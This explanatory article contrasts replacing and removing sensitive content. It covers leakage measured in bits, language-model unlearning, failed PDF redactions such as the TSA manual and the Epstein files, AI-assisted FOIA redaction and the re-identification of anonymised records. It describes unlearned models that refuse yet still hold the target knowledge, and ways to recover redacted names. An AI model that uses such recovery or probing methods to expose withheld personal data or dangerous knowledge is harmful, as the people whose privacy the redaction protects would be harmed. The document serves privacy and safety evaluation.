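# Replacing versus removing dangerous content in AI outputs and internals

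## What it means to replace content and what it means to remove it

Anyone who releases a document, dataset or AI model may have to withhold part of it, such as a witness's name or working knowledge of how to culture a pathogen. That part is the target content. Replacement puts something harmless in its place, or trains a model to produce something harmless instead. Removal changes the document or model so that nothing left in it helps anyone recover the target content. A replacement can also be a removal, but only if neither the new material nor anything around it carries a trace of the old.

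When a clerk blacks out a witness's name in a court file, the black bar is sometimes just a rectangle over text that is still in the file, and a reader can select the text, copy it and paste the name elsewhere. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, tested eleven PDF redaction tools and found two that work this way. The other nine delete the letters but leave a gap about as wide as the name. Because letters differ in width, the gap rules out most names.

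After more training, a language model that could once answer questions about a certain person may reply that it doesn't know. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied such a model in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*. They taught a model invented biographies with photographs, then trained one version of it only to decline questions about some of the people. That version mostly declined open-ended questions about them, but when given four options and no way to decline, it still picked the right one half of the time, compared with a quarter by chance.

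Residual information is whatever a document or model still reveals about the target content after treatment, beyond what anyone could guess without that document or model. For example, a person guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions gets a quarter of them right on average, so only the excess over a quarter counts against the treatment.

### Measuring what is left

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit halves the number of equally likely candidates, so eight equally likely names make 3 bits of uncertainty: three halvings bring eight down to one. When some candidates are likelier than others, the measure is an average called entropy,

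H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

where S is the target content and p(s) is the probability of candidate s before anyone looks at the release. A lopsided list has less entropy than an even one of the same length.

Call the release R. It can be a page, a table, a model's answer or a whole model. The mutual information between S and R is the average amount by which seeing R reduces the uncertainty about S:

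I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R),

where H(S|R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has R. The result is 0 when R is no help at all, and H(S) when R settles the matter. In these terms, removal means I(S;R) = 0.

By the data processing inequality, if somebody computes T from R and from nothing else about S, then I(S;T) ≤ I(S;R). Sharpening, translating or statistically analysing the release therefore cannot add information about S. An invertible step, such as saving a file in another format or writing every name backwards, gives every input its own output, so the output determines the input and the mutual information stays the same. A many-to-one step, such as cutting each name down to its initial, sends several inputs to the same output and can permanently lose information.

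### Eight names

Suppose the witness is one of eight people, all equally likely as far as the reader knows. By the letter widths that Bland and colleagues list for Times New Roman, without extra spacing adjustments, their names form four pairs of exactly equal width: Ball and Bell, Lang and Tang, Dodd and Hood, and Wang and Webb.

| What the clerk does | What the reader gets | Names still possible | Bits leaked |
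|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a bar over live text | The name, by copy and paste | 1 | 3 |
| Deletes the name and leaves the gap | Its width | 2 | 2 |
| Writes a fixed code number for each name | With the key, the name | 1 | 3 |
| Writes the same code number | Without the key, a number | 8 | 0 |
| Writes a name drawn at random from the eight | A name unrelated to the true one | 8 | 0 |

The gap leaks 2 bits only because the letters in this typeface have different widths. In a typewriter font, where all letters have the same width, these eight four-letter names would leave identical gaps and leak zero bits.

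The code is invertible, so it destroys no information, but secrecy now depends on the key. A reader without the key gets zero information only if the clerk assigned the numbers at random. If the numbers follow alphabetical order, anyone who guesses this has the key.

A random stand-in leaks zero bits about the name only if the draw ignores the true name, so one time in eight it will print the true name. If the clerk draws again whenever that happens, the reader can rule out whichever name appears, which leaves seven candidates and leaks log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. Even with a correct draw, the rest of the text can reveal the name. If the next sentence says the witness was the town's mayor at the time, the reader can identify the witness whatever name is printed.

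### What the reader already knows

All of these figures assume a reader who starts with eight equally likely names. *Information Leakage Games* (2017) describes leakage as a comparison between what an adversary could guess before seeing the output and what they can guess after, so it depends on the adversary. For example, a reporter who already knows the name learns nothing about it even from an uncovered page.

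An adversary can also combine a release with knowledge from elsewhere, called auxiliary information. If the court's calendar shows that only Ball, Lang, Dodd and Webb were due to testify, the calendar leaves four names and the gap leaves two, but together they leave one. This doesn't break the data processing inequality, which covers only what people compute from the release alone. For an adversary with auxiliary information A, I(S;R|A) measures what the release leaks beyond what A already gave away. The code number is the extreme case, since it leaks 0 bits by itself and 3 bits to someone who has the key. Claiming that content has been removed therefore means making a claim about every A an adversary might hold, and nobody can list them all.

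The number of bits leaked is also a poor measure of the chance of exposure. When all eight names are equally likely, the starting uncertainty is 3 bits, the gap leaks 2, and the adversary's best guess after seeing the gap is right 50% of the time. If Bell is instead as likely as the other seven names put together, the starting uncertainty is 2.4 bits and the gap leaks only 1.7, but the best guess is right 71% of the time.

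The same thing happens with real surnames. Bland and colleagues used a list of 151,671 American surnames. When all were treated as equally likely, the starting uncertainty was 17.2 bits. The number of letters in a name leaked 2.9 bits. Its exact width in 10-point Times New Roman leaked 8.2 bits, but the adversary's guess still succeeded less than 1% of the time. When they weighted the surnames by their frequency in voter registration records, the starting uncertainty was 13.1 bits, the width leaked 7.8 bits, and the guess succeeded 28% of the time.

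Mutual information also doesn't measure how much computation it takes to extract information. If someone enciphers a long message with a short key, usually only one key turns it back into sensible text. The ciphertext then determines the message in principle, so the mutual information is high, even though no one may have the computing power to find the key. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes a measure of only the information that a limited class of predictors can extract. By that measure, processing can create information, since deciphering a message makes it usable. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applies the idea to neural networks. What a network computes from a text can't contain more information about a question than the text did, but it can make that information easier to use. Zero mutual information therefore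 protects against an adversary with any amount of computing power, given the stated prior. A high value describes the worst case, and a real adversary may never be able to extract that much.

### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training gradually adjusts to make the model better at predicting the next token of its training text. Text passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its own weights to compute a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, which the next layer takes as input.

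Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, write the last stretch as a chain:

context → hidden state → scores → token.

The model uses its final hidden state to score every token in its vocabulary, then samples the next token, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. By the data processing inequality, the token can't carry more information about S than the hidden state does. It can easily carry less, so a model's output may omit information that its hidden states still encode.

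Very little of a prompt disappears inside the model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts lead to different hidden states, so anyone who has the hidden states can recover the prompt exactly. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the conditions for the proof hold for GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, so only one text matches a given set of hidden states and the remaining difficulty is computing it. A model that reads a confidential memo and declines to repeat it therefore still holds the full text in its hidden states.

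In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a small network to show the difference between hidden and lost information. The network compresses sixteen features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained the output for one feature, B, towards zero while keeping the compression step fixed. Afterwards, the output ranked an input with B above an input without it about half of the time, no better than chance. Restoring a single number, the bias added to B's output, raised this to about 82%. Most of the signal had remained just below the threshold at which the output switches on.

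Some of the information was lost, though, because in these networks B shared an axis with another feature, A, which pointed the opposite way. The four numbers therefore contained only the difference between the two. An input with A at 0.3 and no B gives the same four numbers as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no later repair can recover which input it was.

Content can survive in three places, each open to different people: the visible output, the context around it, and the internals. Anyone can read the visible output, which is the page on screen or the model's reply. Using the context takes more work, because the reader has to infer the content from the width of a gap and the neighbouring sentences in a file, or from related questions that a model still answers. The internals are the text layer of a PDF or the hidden states and weights of a model. Anyone who receives a PDF can open its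 text layer, but only the developer or an intruder can reach a model's internals, unless the developer publishes the weights.

### Unlearning and the reference model

Developers can change a trained model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, usually much more briefly, on selected examples. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. The examples that define this knowledge are called the forget set.

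Researchers dispute the "or" in that definition. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), counts both kinds as unlearning and sorts methods by whether they intend removal or suppression. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) proposes reserving the word for the deletion of data. Under its definition, unlearning is exact if it produces models with the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on the training data without the forget set. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different weights. Unlearning is approximate if the two distributions lie within a stated tolerance of each other, by a stated measure of distance. Training a model to reply "I don't know" falls outside the definition, and *Position* classifies it as behavioural refusal.

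Using a model trained without the target content as the reference changes what counts as a good score. A model that refuses everything scores zero on questions about the forget set, while the reference model scores higher because it guesses and is sometimes right. Scoring below chance can even leak information. Chen and colleagues point out that if a model always ranks the correct option last, an adversary can find it by picking the option to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

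*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) instead compares the same model before and after treatment. It defines "residual knowledge" as the information about whether a text belonged to the forget set that the model's hidden states carry both before and after treatment. The reference model instead shows how much a model would have known anyway.

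### Why removal is harder to define for a model

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) contrast models with databases. An operator can find and delete a database entry, but there is no clean way to find a single training example in a model's weights and remove it. Ren and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the way models store knowledge, entangled across millions or billions of weights. A developer can instead delete the example from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Researchers often call this the gold standard, but it is often prohibitively expensive for today's large models.

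Even a model retrained without particular data may reveal the target content, because the same fact may occur in the data that remains. Yoon and colleagues argue that the retrained model should then be able to answer questions about the fact, and so should a correctly unlearned one. Bogen and colleagues add cases in which the remaining data doesn't contain the content. A model that never saw a certain phone number may still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A model that learned from the records of similar people may reveal a person's state of health to a user who types in that person's age and address.

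To get a reference model for some content, a developer has to decide which data contain it. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to show how arbitrary this decision gets. Deleting every copyrighted picture of him that the developer can identify still leaves photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might work, but it would also delete a great deal that nobody wanted to remove.

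Removing a fact can also leave behind other facts that imply it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), which predates Reisizadeh and colleagues' paper of the same title, describes a model that seemed to have unlearned that the company Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model's uncertainty about that statement, measured as entropy, had roughly tripled, from 0.41 to 1.21. But it was still fairly sure that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties (entropy 0.73) and surer that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place (0.36). Together, those two statements imply the first.

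Under the stricter definition in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), a model has deeply unlearned a fact only if it neither retains the fact nor retains other facts from which a given set of rules can deduce it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) sets the same requirement and describes the task as working backwards from the target fact to the premises that a developer must remove.

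Removing premises also removes useful knowledge. *UnUnlearning* (2024) gives the example of a hypothetical model that has perfectly unlearned the concept of a tiger. The model still knows what ears, tails and stripes are, and it needs stripes to recognise a zebra, so a user can reintroduce the concept by describing a big striped cat in the prompt. The paper describes the same conflict between keeping high-school chemistry and removing bomb-making. Deep unlearning also holds only relative to the chosen rules, and an adversary who supplies one missing premise can make the fact deducible again, much as the court calendar did for the gap in the witness list.

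## Failed redactions: what covering or deleting text leaves behind

Redaction means blacking out or deleting passages of a document before release. The word once meant editing a text into shape, and *'Redact' resurfaces with the Epstein files* (Kaur, 2025) dates the present meaning to the mid-twentieth century. US agencies adopted the solid black rectangle as photocopying spread and after the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 gave the public a right to see government records. They still use the rectangle, but most documents are now computer files, which can hold much more than the reader sees.

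### A cover over live text

A page in a PDF file is usually a list of drawing instructions that the viewing program carries out in order. One instruction prints a string of letters at a certain position, and another draws a filled rectangle. A black rectangle drawn after a line of text hides that line on the screen, but the rectangle is a separate object, so copying that part of the page still copies the text.

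Bland and colleagues searched about ten million US court documents for this fault and found it in 710. Under the boxes they found 6,541 names and roughly 140,000 words in all, including whole paragraphs. They also searched collections of agency records and found no cases there. The two redaction tools that only drew a box, PDFzorro and PDFescape Online, have since been fixed.

In March 2009, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers in the United States, published its screening manual with movable boxes covering text that was still in the file. The manual accompanied a call for bids to run screening at seven airports in Montana. It contained sample credentials of air marshals and CIA officers, and named the countries whose travellers always received extra screening.

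The DHS Office of Inspector General's *TSA's Breach of Sensitive Security Information* (2010) traces the mistake to a rushed afternoon in July 2008. The office that handled redactions normally had three people review a document in turn. Pressed for time, it held a single meeting instead and left one participant to produce the files, which went out about two hours after the meeting began. The office's written instructions led staff to create two redacted versions that had the same name and looked the same, but only one made the text inaccessible. Staff also skipped the only quality check, a text search of the finished file, which would have found the covered passages.

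Colleagues reported twice, in August 2008 and March 2009, that the header and footer marking each page of the file as sensitive were still visible. In March the redaction office blacked out those markings, left the text under the other boxes in place, and returned the file to be reposted. It stayed online until December. Schneier (2009), in *TSA Publishes Standard Operating Procedures*, noted that the agency had put five employees on leave, and worried that such embarrassments would lead agencies to stop releasing documents at all.

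In 2019, court filings in the case of Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, had the same fault. Bland and colleagues list this case among several well-known failures.

In December 2025, the US Justice Department began releasing its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as a new law required. News outlets soon reported that readers could copy text from under the black boxes. The recoverable text was in older court exhibits that the department had published before, though accounts often wrongly place it in the new release. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* describes a successful attempt to recover text from an exhibit in a civil case brought by the US Virgin Islands.

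*A case study in PDF forensics* (Wyatt, 2025), written for the PDF Association, an industry body, found that the first seven datasets in the new release were correctly redacted. The pages were images, and the department had written the black boxes into the pixels, so there was no text underneath to copy. Every page of the new release has a serial number beginning with "EFTA", which distinguishes it from the older exhibits. Wyatt closely inspected only a small random sample of the 4,085 PDFs, so the study could have missed some faulty files.

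Covering text can fail on paper too. Kaur mentions that Sony revealed confidential information about its PlayStation business in 2023 because someone had redacted documents with a marker pen. Print can show through in a scan even when the ink looks solid on paper. Blurring or pixelating a word isn't safe either, because the resulting pattern depends on the word underneath. Bland and colleagues cite 2016 work in which Hill and colleagues recovered both blurred and pixelated text.

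### Copies elsewhere in the file

Sometimes the passage is properly covered or deleted, but the same information remains elsewhere in the document. The European Union's vaccine contract with AstraZeneca revealed funding details in the PDF's bookmarks, the list of headings a viewer shows beside the page. The index to a transcript of an interview with Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell revealed redacted information about Bill Clinton.

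Earlier versions of a document can also contain copies of deleted text. A program can save an edit to a PDF by adding the changes to the end of the file and leaving the original as it was. Viewers read the file from the end, so they show only the latest version. If someone deletes a name and saves the file this way, the name may still be in the older part.

Wyatt found such additions in the Epstein files, where the department had used them to stamp serial numbers on the pages. One contained metadata (information about the file itself) that ordinary PDF software doesn't display. It gave only a date and the names of two programs, so it harmed nobody, but a process designed to strip out metadata had missed it. The department was more thorough with photographs. JPEG images can contain the camera's serial number and where the picture was taken, and the release contained no JPEGs. The department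 had apparently converted them all to coarse bitmaps with 256 colours, which also blurred small details.

The Australian government systematically checked whether redacted content remained in PDF files in *An Examination of the Redaction Functionality of Adobe Acrobat Pro DC 2017* (2018). Its testers wrote a short document containing a password, turned it into PDFs with five programs, and redacted the password with Acrobat. Acrobat deleted the text and any earlier revisions of it. When the password was part of a picture, Acrobat changed the pixels. A separate "sanitisation" function removed the metadata.

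Even so, the testers recovered the password from the PDFs made with two of the programs, CutePDF and LibreOffice. It was in the font map, a table that matches each code in the file to a character. Those two programs list the characters in the order they first occur in the document. Acrobat keeps the table as long as any text in that font remains, and sanitising the file did not remove it. The table lists each character only once, so ordinary prose would mostly leave a jumble, but in this test the whole password was legible.

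### Text deleted, shape kept

Deleting the letters from every part of the file still leaves a gap. Most redaction tools keep the rest of the line exactly where it was, so the width of the gap narrows down what the deleted text could be, as it did for the eight possible witnesses.

In Times New Roman, the letters i, j, l and t are each 569 font units wide, a, c, e and z are each 909, and m is 1,593. The letters of "martian" add up to 6,256 units, as do those of "templar" and "mineral". Bland and colleagues call such a set a width equivalence class. A reader can't tell from a 6,256-unit gap which of these words is missing, but can rule out "cat", which is 2,387 units wide. No other letter is exactly as wide as m, so a reader can identify a single missing m from the width of its gap.

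As early as 2004, Claire Whelan and David Naccache worked out a blacked-out country name in an Iraq War memo by fitting images of printed letters into the space. Bland and colleagues later found a second, much finer leak, which comes from the way Microsoft Word saves a document as a PDF.

Word lays out a line using its own internal letter widths, which differ slightly from the widths in the font. When it saves the PDF, it adds up these differences from left to right along the line. Once the total exceeds three thousandths of the font size, Word moves a letter to correct it. The movements are far too small to see. In 12-point type, the file records them in units of 0.0042 millimetres.

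Suppose two names are equally wide, but the running total is 0.0025 at the end of one and 0.0010 at the end of the other. If the next letter on the line adds 0.0010, only the first total goes over the limit, so Word shifts that letter only when it follows the first name. Word makes these shifts before anyone redacts the PDF. A redaction tool that deletes the name but keeps the letters after it exactly where they were therefore also keeps their shifts, which depend on the deleted name.

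To measure the leak, Bland and colleagues spent several months working out Word's rules. They then simulated redactions of names in newspaper text, again weighting the names by voter registration records. The table gives their results for 10-point type. "Width only" means a PDF without shifts, such as one exported from Google Docs, and "width and shifts" means one saved from Word versions 2007 to 2016.

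| Typeface and what remains | Surname: bits leaked, of 13.1 | Surname: correct guesses | Full name: bits leaked, of 19.6 | Full name: correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman, width only | 7.8 | 28% | 9.2 | 4% |
| Times New Roman, width and shifts | 10.8 | 59% | 13.8 | 20% |
| Calibri, width only | 11.4 | 66% | 13.2 | 16% |
| Calibri, width and shifts | 12.2 | 81% | 15.9 | 38% |

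Calibri, which became the default font in Microsoft Office in 2007, does worst because its letters have more varied widths. (The 81% comes from the paper's detailed results, but its conclusion gives 14% for what seems to be the same case.) Without the weighting, Bland and colleagues estimate that a typical Word document leaks about 13 bits of information about a surname, enough to pick out one person from 8,000 equally likely candidates, such as the employees of a company.

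Redacted words are even easier to guess when they come from a short list. There are only about 500 nationalities and similar terms, and a few of them appear in the news far more often than the rest. In Times New Roman, the width of the redacted term alone was enough to guess it correctly 95% of the time.

The simulations assume that the adversary knows exactly which software produced the page and has a list that includes the right name. Real documents were harder to attack. Bland and colleagues found 769 redacted names in released agency records and inspectors' reports that suited an automated attack, and compared them with a list of 15 billion combinations of first name and surname. Of these, 421 matched nothing on the list. The rest had a median of 494 candidates in the agency records and 1,081 in the inspectors' reports, and only three matched a single name. Nine redacted nationalities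 in a national security archive were much easier to narrow down, with five matching only one candidate.

So the method usually rules out names rather than revealing one. That may be enough to identify the person if the reader knows who worked in the office, since 494 names from the whole country may include only one person who worked there.

### Long passages and page images

Long redactions are much safer than short ones. The shape of a gap reveals a limited number of bits however much text is missing, while the number of possible texts multiplies with every added word. Bland and colleagues calculated that there are 9 × 10²² arbitrary strings of 3 to 16 letters, or about 76 bits, and that the width in Times New Roman leaks about 8 bits. That leaves far too many strings to search.

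Real sentences are more predictable than arbitrary strings, so the words around a redaction can make its contents easy to guess, and its width can then confirm the guess. Bland and colleagues found the language models of their time too imprecise for this, but expected larger ones such as GPT-4 to make redactions of several words easier to attack. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so long redactions offer less protection than they did.

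Deleted numbers are hard to recover because most fonts give all digits the same width, so the gap left by a phone number shows only how many digits it had. In a sample of 100 real redactions, 52 were personal names, 26 were phrases too long to attack and 17 were numbers.

Turning the page into an image removes the hidden positions and leaves only the pixels. Bland and colleagues tested how much this helps by inserting each of 235,560 names into lines from court documents. The exact gaps had 2,017 different widths, which leak about 11 bits of information. An image at 300 pixels per inch can't record such fine differences, so only 252 widths remained distinguishable, which leak about 8 bits. At 600 pixels per inch, 377 widths remained, which leak 8.6 bits. The true leak may be larger, because the experiment didn't count the grey pixels along the edges of letters, which can reveal positions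 finer than a whole pixel.

The Epstein release has a simpler version of the problem because many of its documents are in Courier, a typewriter font in which every character has the same width. Wyatt points out that a reader can count the missing characters by lining up a black box with the text above and below it, even though the redaction is otherwise sound.

Offices often run text recognition on scanned pages, which adds an invisible layer of searchable text over the image. If they redact first, the software can only read what is still visible. If they run text recognition first, the invisible layer records where each word began and ended, and Bland and colleagues found that enough of this record survives redaction to reveal the width of the removed text.

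### Defences

The safest method is to change the original document before making the PDF. The US National Security Agency recommends replacing the sensitive text in the Word file with meaningless text, such as a letter x or the word REDACTED. Word then lays out the line around the replacement, so neither the gap nor the shifts depend on the name. Replacing the name this way also removes it, at least from the layout. Bland and colleagues consider this method probably the only perfectly secure way to protect the text. They also suggest using a plausible false name to mislead anyone who tries to work out the true one.

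Many offices can't do this, because they no longer have the original file or because the law forbids them to alter it. How much their redactions leave behind then depends heavily on the tool they use. Bland and colleagues tested eleven tools, and four of them (PdfElement, Qoppa PDF Studio, Foxit and Nitro) kept both the width and the shifts. Opentext Brava and iText pdfSweep removed the shifts but kept the width. Brava also replaced each deleted character with a space, which revealed how many characters had been deleted. Rapid Redact and redactpdf.com turned the page into an image. Adobe's tool appeared to do the same in most cases, although Adobe denied this. When the user postponed saving the file, Adobe's tool left both the width and the shifts.

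In the Australian test, a redaction counted as successful if no redacted data remained anywhere in the file's structure. PDFs made by Word or by Adobe's own programs passed, and the testers advised organisations to check that a PDF came from one of these before redacting it. But PDFs saved from Word are the ones in which the letters next to a redaction are shifted in ways that give clues to the removed text. A search for leftover data won't find these shifts, because they belong to letters that were not redacted.

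Bland and colleagues advise redacting the whole line on which a name appears, or at least enough of the surrounding words to make guessing hard. Their software can remove the shifts, convert the text to a font with equal letter widths and round up the gaps. After the font change alone, a redaction leaks less than five bits of information.

All of these measures have drawbacks. Altering fonts and spacing means the page is no longer a faithful copy of the original, which matters because agencies release redacted documents partly to show that they have nothing else to hide. Blacking out a whole line withholds words the public may have a right to read. Page images can't be searched, and the DHS Office of Inspector General noted that the TSA's locked image files seemed to break federal accessibility rules because blind readers' software couldn't read the text that was meant to be public. Running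 text recognition after the redaction partly solves this.

The Inspector General mainly recommended that the TSA have someone other than the person who made the redactions search the finished file for the words that should be gone, and that both the sender and the recipient check the file again. Such a search finds text under boxes, but not the information that text widths and position shifts can reveal.

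### Finding the passages

Deletion software removes only what someone has marked, and people overlook things. In early 2026 the Justice Department published the unredacted names of many Epstein victims, then took down several thousand documents, according to The Daily Beast. A better deletion method wouldn't have helped, because nobody had marked those names. Officials said that the errors were limited and that they corrected them when notified, To Vima reported. The department's Office of the Inspector General opened a review of the department's compliance with the law (*DOJ OIG Announces Initiation of Audit*).

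Reviewers also make different decisions about the same text. Kaur describes a document in which the department blacked out Trump's name in one copy but left it visible in another. Anyone with both copies can read whatever is visible in either.

Artificial intelligence could help most with this part of the work. A language model can read far more pages than a team of people and apply one rule to every copy. US agencies were already planning to use it for requests under the Freedom of Information Act by September 2026. *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) summarised a Washington Post investigation, which reported that Customs and Border Protection was acquiring a tool from Google, the Interior Department was using one from Microsoft, and the Justice Department was using one from Veritone. Employees still review the tools' suggestions.

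Robles (2026), in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*, reported at the end of November on a trial by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). According to HHS's own *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*, the system processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, roughly eleven per page. HHS puts the error rate below 5%, but doesn't separate missed passages, which can expose a person, from needless redactions, which only withhold information from the public. It also says that the pages people checked by hand contained no missed names, personal addresses or identifying numbers, but doesn't say how many pages they checked.

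HHS says that its analysts approve every suggestion. But approving suggestions is a different task from reading a page for what the system missed, and a tired analyst may not do both. Yildirim warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. Analysts are also under considerable pressure to work quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year, a million more than a decade earlier. It also says the Justice Department still hasn't issued the AI guidance that an advisory subcommittee called for in 2024.

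It is also easy to give AI too much credit or blame. In November 2026, a sworn declaration identified Everlaw, which offers generative AI tools, as the software the Justice Department had used to review the Epstein files. But Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether reviewers had used those tools on the passages in question.

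Even a system that finds every name needs a tool to delete them. If that tool keeps the gap and the shifts, a name marked by AI leaks as much as one marked by a clerk. Finding and deleting also need different checks. Searching the finished file for a list of names tests the deletion, but a name that nobody noticed won't be on the list. To test the finding, someone has to read a sample of the original pages without seeing the system's suggestions, then compare the results.

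## Re-identification: what records reveal once names are gone

Suppose a hospital deletes every patient's name from its records without leaving a gap. Each record still contains a date of birth, a postal code and a diagnosis, and someone may be able to work out whom it describes. Re-identification usually relies on linkage, which means matching the nameless record with another source that has some of the same details and also a name. That second source, which can be as ordinary as a voter list, is the adversary's auxiliary information.

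Details that are harmless separately can identify a person in combination. About 35,000 people lived in the Massachusetts ZIP code 02138 in the late 1990s. Knowing only someone's sex rules out about half of them, and knowing only their birthday, without the year, leaves about a hundred. But sex and full date of birth together have roughly 58,000 possible values over an eighty-year lifespan, which is more than the number of residents, so many residents share their combination with no one else there.

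The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that date of birth, sex and ZIP code single out 87% of Americans, according to Health Data Management's *Data Re-identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*. Barth-Jones (2012) cites a later estimate of 63% in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*. The risk is uneven because people of the same age cluster. ZIP code 02138 is full of students, and only about 6% of its roughly 1,000 twenty-year-old men had a birth date that no other man there shared.

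### The governor's hospital record

In the 1990s, the Group Insurance Commission, which handled health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, gave researchers hospital records without names or addresses. The records still included each patient's date of birth, sex and ZIP code. Sweeney, then a graduate student, linked these details to the Cambridge voter list, which cost $20 and included the same three details next to each voter's name.

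Sweeney's best-known target was the state's governor, William Weld, who lived in Cambridge. According to the usual account, six people on the voter list shared Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of the three lived in his ZIP code. Picking one person out of the 54,805 voters on it takes 15.7 bits of information. The date of birth supplied about 13 of them, sex supplied one, and the ZIP code supplied the rest.

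Barth-Jones objects that the voter list covered only about 55% of the city's residents. Weld was the only man on the list with those details, but the hospital record could have belonged to an unregistered neighbour who shared them. The 2000 census counted 174 fifty-year-old men in the district. The chance that none of the other 173 had Weld's birthday is (364/365)¹⁷³, or 62%. Barth-Jones concludes that a match based on the voter list alone was only about two-thirds likely to be right.

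News reports made the match convincing. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests, the diagnosis of influenza and the discharge the next day. Anyone who had read these reports could have found his record without the voter list. Barth-Jones concludes that the case was atypical, since newspapers cover few patients' hospital stays. That is fair, but a patient's colleagues and relatives often know similar details. The news reports were also auxiliary information, and the people who prepared the data had no control over them.

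The case influenced the US health privacy rules that took effect in 2003. Under their Safe Harbor standard, a released record can normally give only the year of birth and the first three digits of the ZIP code. Barth-Jones calculates that 7,299 other people would then have matched Weld's details.

### Unique in the data and unique in the population

Published files are often samples, so a record can be unique in the file even though many people outside it share the same details. Organisations sometimes argue that sampling protects people, since nobody can be sure that a matching record belongs to the person they have in mind.

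Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, calculated how much doubt sampling really leaves. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen person has a given set of details, and n the size of the population. If one person has those details, the chance that nobody else does is

ξ = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

A match can be right even when the person isn't unique. If three people share the details, a guess between them is right a third of the time. Averaging over the possible numbers of people gives the chance that a match is correct, which simplifies to

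κ = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / (np).

Rocher and colleagues estimated a 58% chance that Weld was unique (ξ) and a 77% chance that the match to him was correct (κ). By the same reasoning, Barth-Jones's 62% underestimates the chance that the match was correct, because it counts every case in which another man shared Weld's birthday as a failure. If the hospital data had also included his number of children (five), the match would have been 99.8% likely to be correct.

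An adversary has to estimate p to use these formulas. Rocher and colleagues estimated it with a statistical model that learns how common each detail is and which details tend to occur together. They trained the model on 1% samples of US census data and picked out the people it rated more than 95% likely to be unique. About 5% of those people were not unique. A sample gives little deniability to someone with an unusual combination of details, because the adversary can calculate how unusual the combination is.

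They also estimated that fifteen demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. The paper's abstract extends this to all Americans. To identify a unique person, the adversary still needs a source that lists those fifteen attributes correctly next to a name, and Barth-Jones points out that real lists have errors, missing people and old addresses. Each of these can hide the right match or produce a wrong one.

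### Reversible codes and revealing trails

Researchers often need to know which records belong to the same person, so publishers replace each name with a code. Someone may still turn the code back into the name, or the records that share a code may be enough to identify the person, no matter what the code is.

New York's taxi records had the first fault. The city published trip details with a hash in place of each cab's medallion number, the licence number painted on the car. A hash function turns any input into a scrambled string that nobody can feasibly reverse. But the same input always gives the same string, and there aren't many medallion numbers. One common pattern is a digit, a letter and two more digits, which allows only 26,000 numbers. A computer can hash every possible number almost instantly, and anyone with the resulting list can look up the number behind each hash. Replacing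 the medallion numbers with random codes would have prevented this.

Random codes wouldn't have hidden the trips themselves. Rocher and colleagues mention that researchers could single out individuals in the New York data from their journeys. Someone who saw a passenger get into a cab could look for the trip that started at that time and place and learn where it ended.

AOL's search logs had only this second fault. In August 2006, the internet company published searches by about 657,000 users, with an arbitrary number in place of each user's name. No calculation could turn the number 4417749 into a name, but it was the same on every search by that user, so it linked searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular subdivision and several people named Arnold. Schneier (2006), in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, quotes the New York Times report that traced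 the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed they were hers.

Giving each search a new number would have broken this trail, but it would also have made the logs useless for studying how people refine a search. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, consider the case weak evidence against anonymisation, because AOL hadn't treated the searches at all, which left direct identifiers in the data, and this user's searches included their own town and name.

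### Film ratings

The Netflix case is harder to dismiss because film ratings contain no names or addresses. Netflix published the ratings of 500,000 subscribers, about an eighth of its customers, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Each record listed the films a subscriber had rated, with the scores and dates.

*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a few ratings can be enough to find someone's record. Identifying one subscriber among 500,000 takes about 19 bits of information. A single rating usually supplies only a few bits, since hundreds of other people have seen the same film, but several ratings together can supply enough. Most people have also rated some obscure films, which narrow the search much faster. For the vast majority of subscribers, no other record in the dataset was similar.

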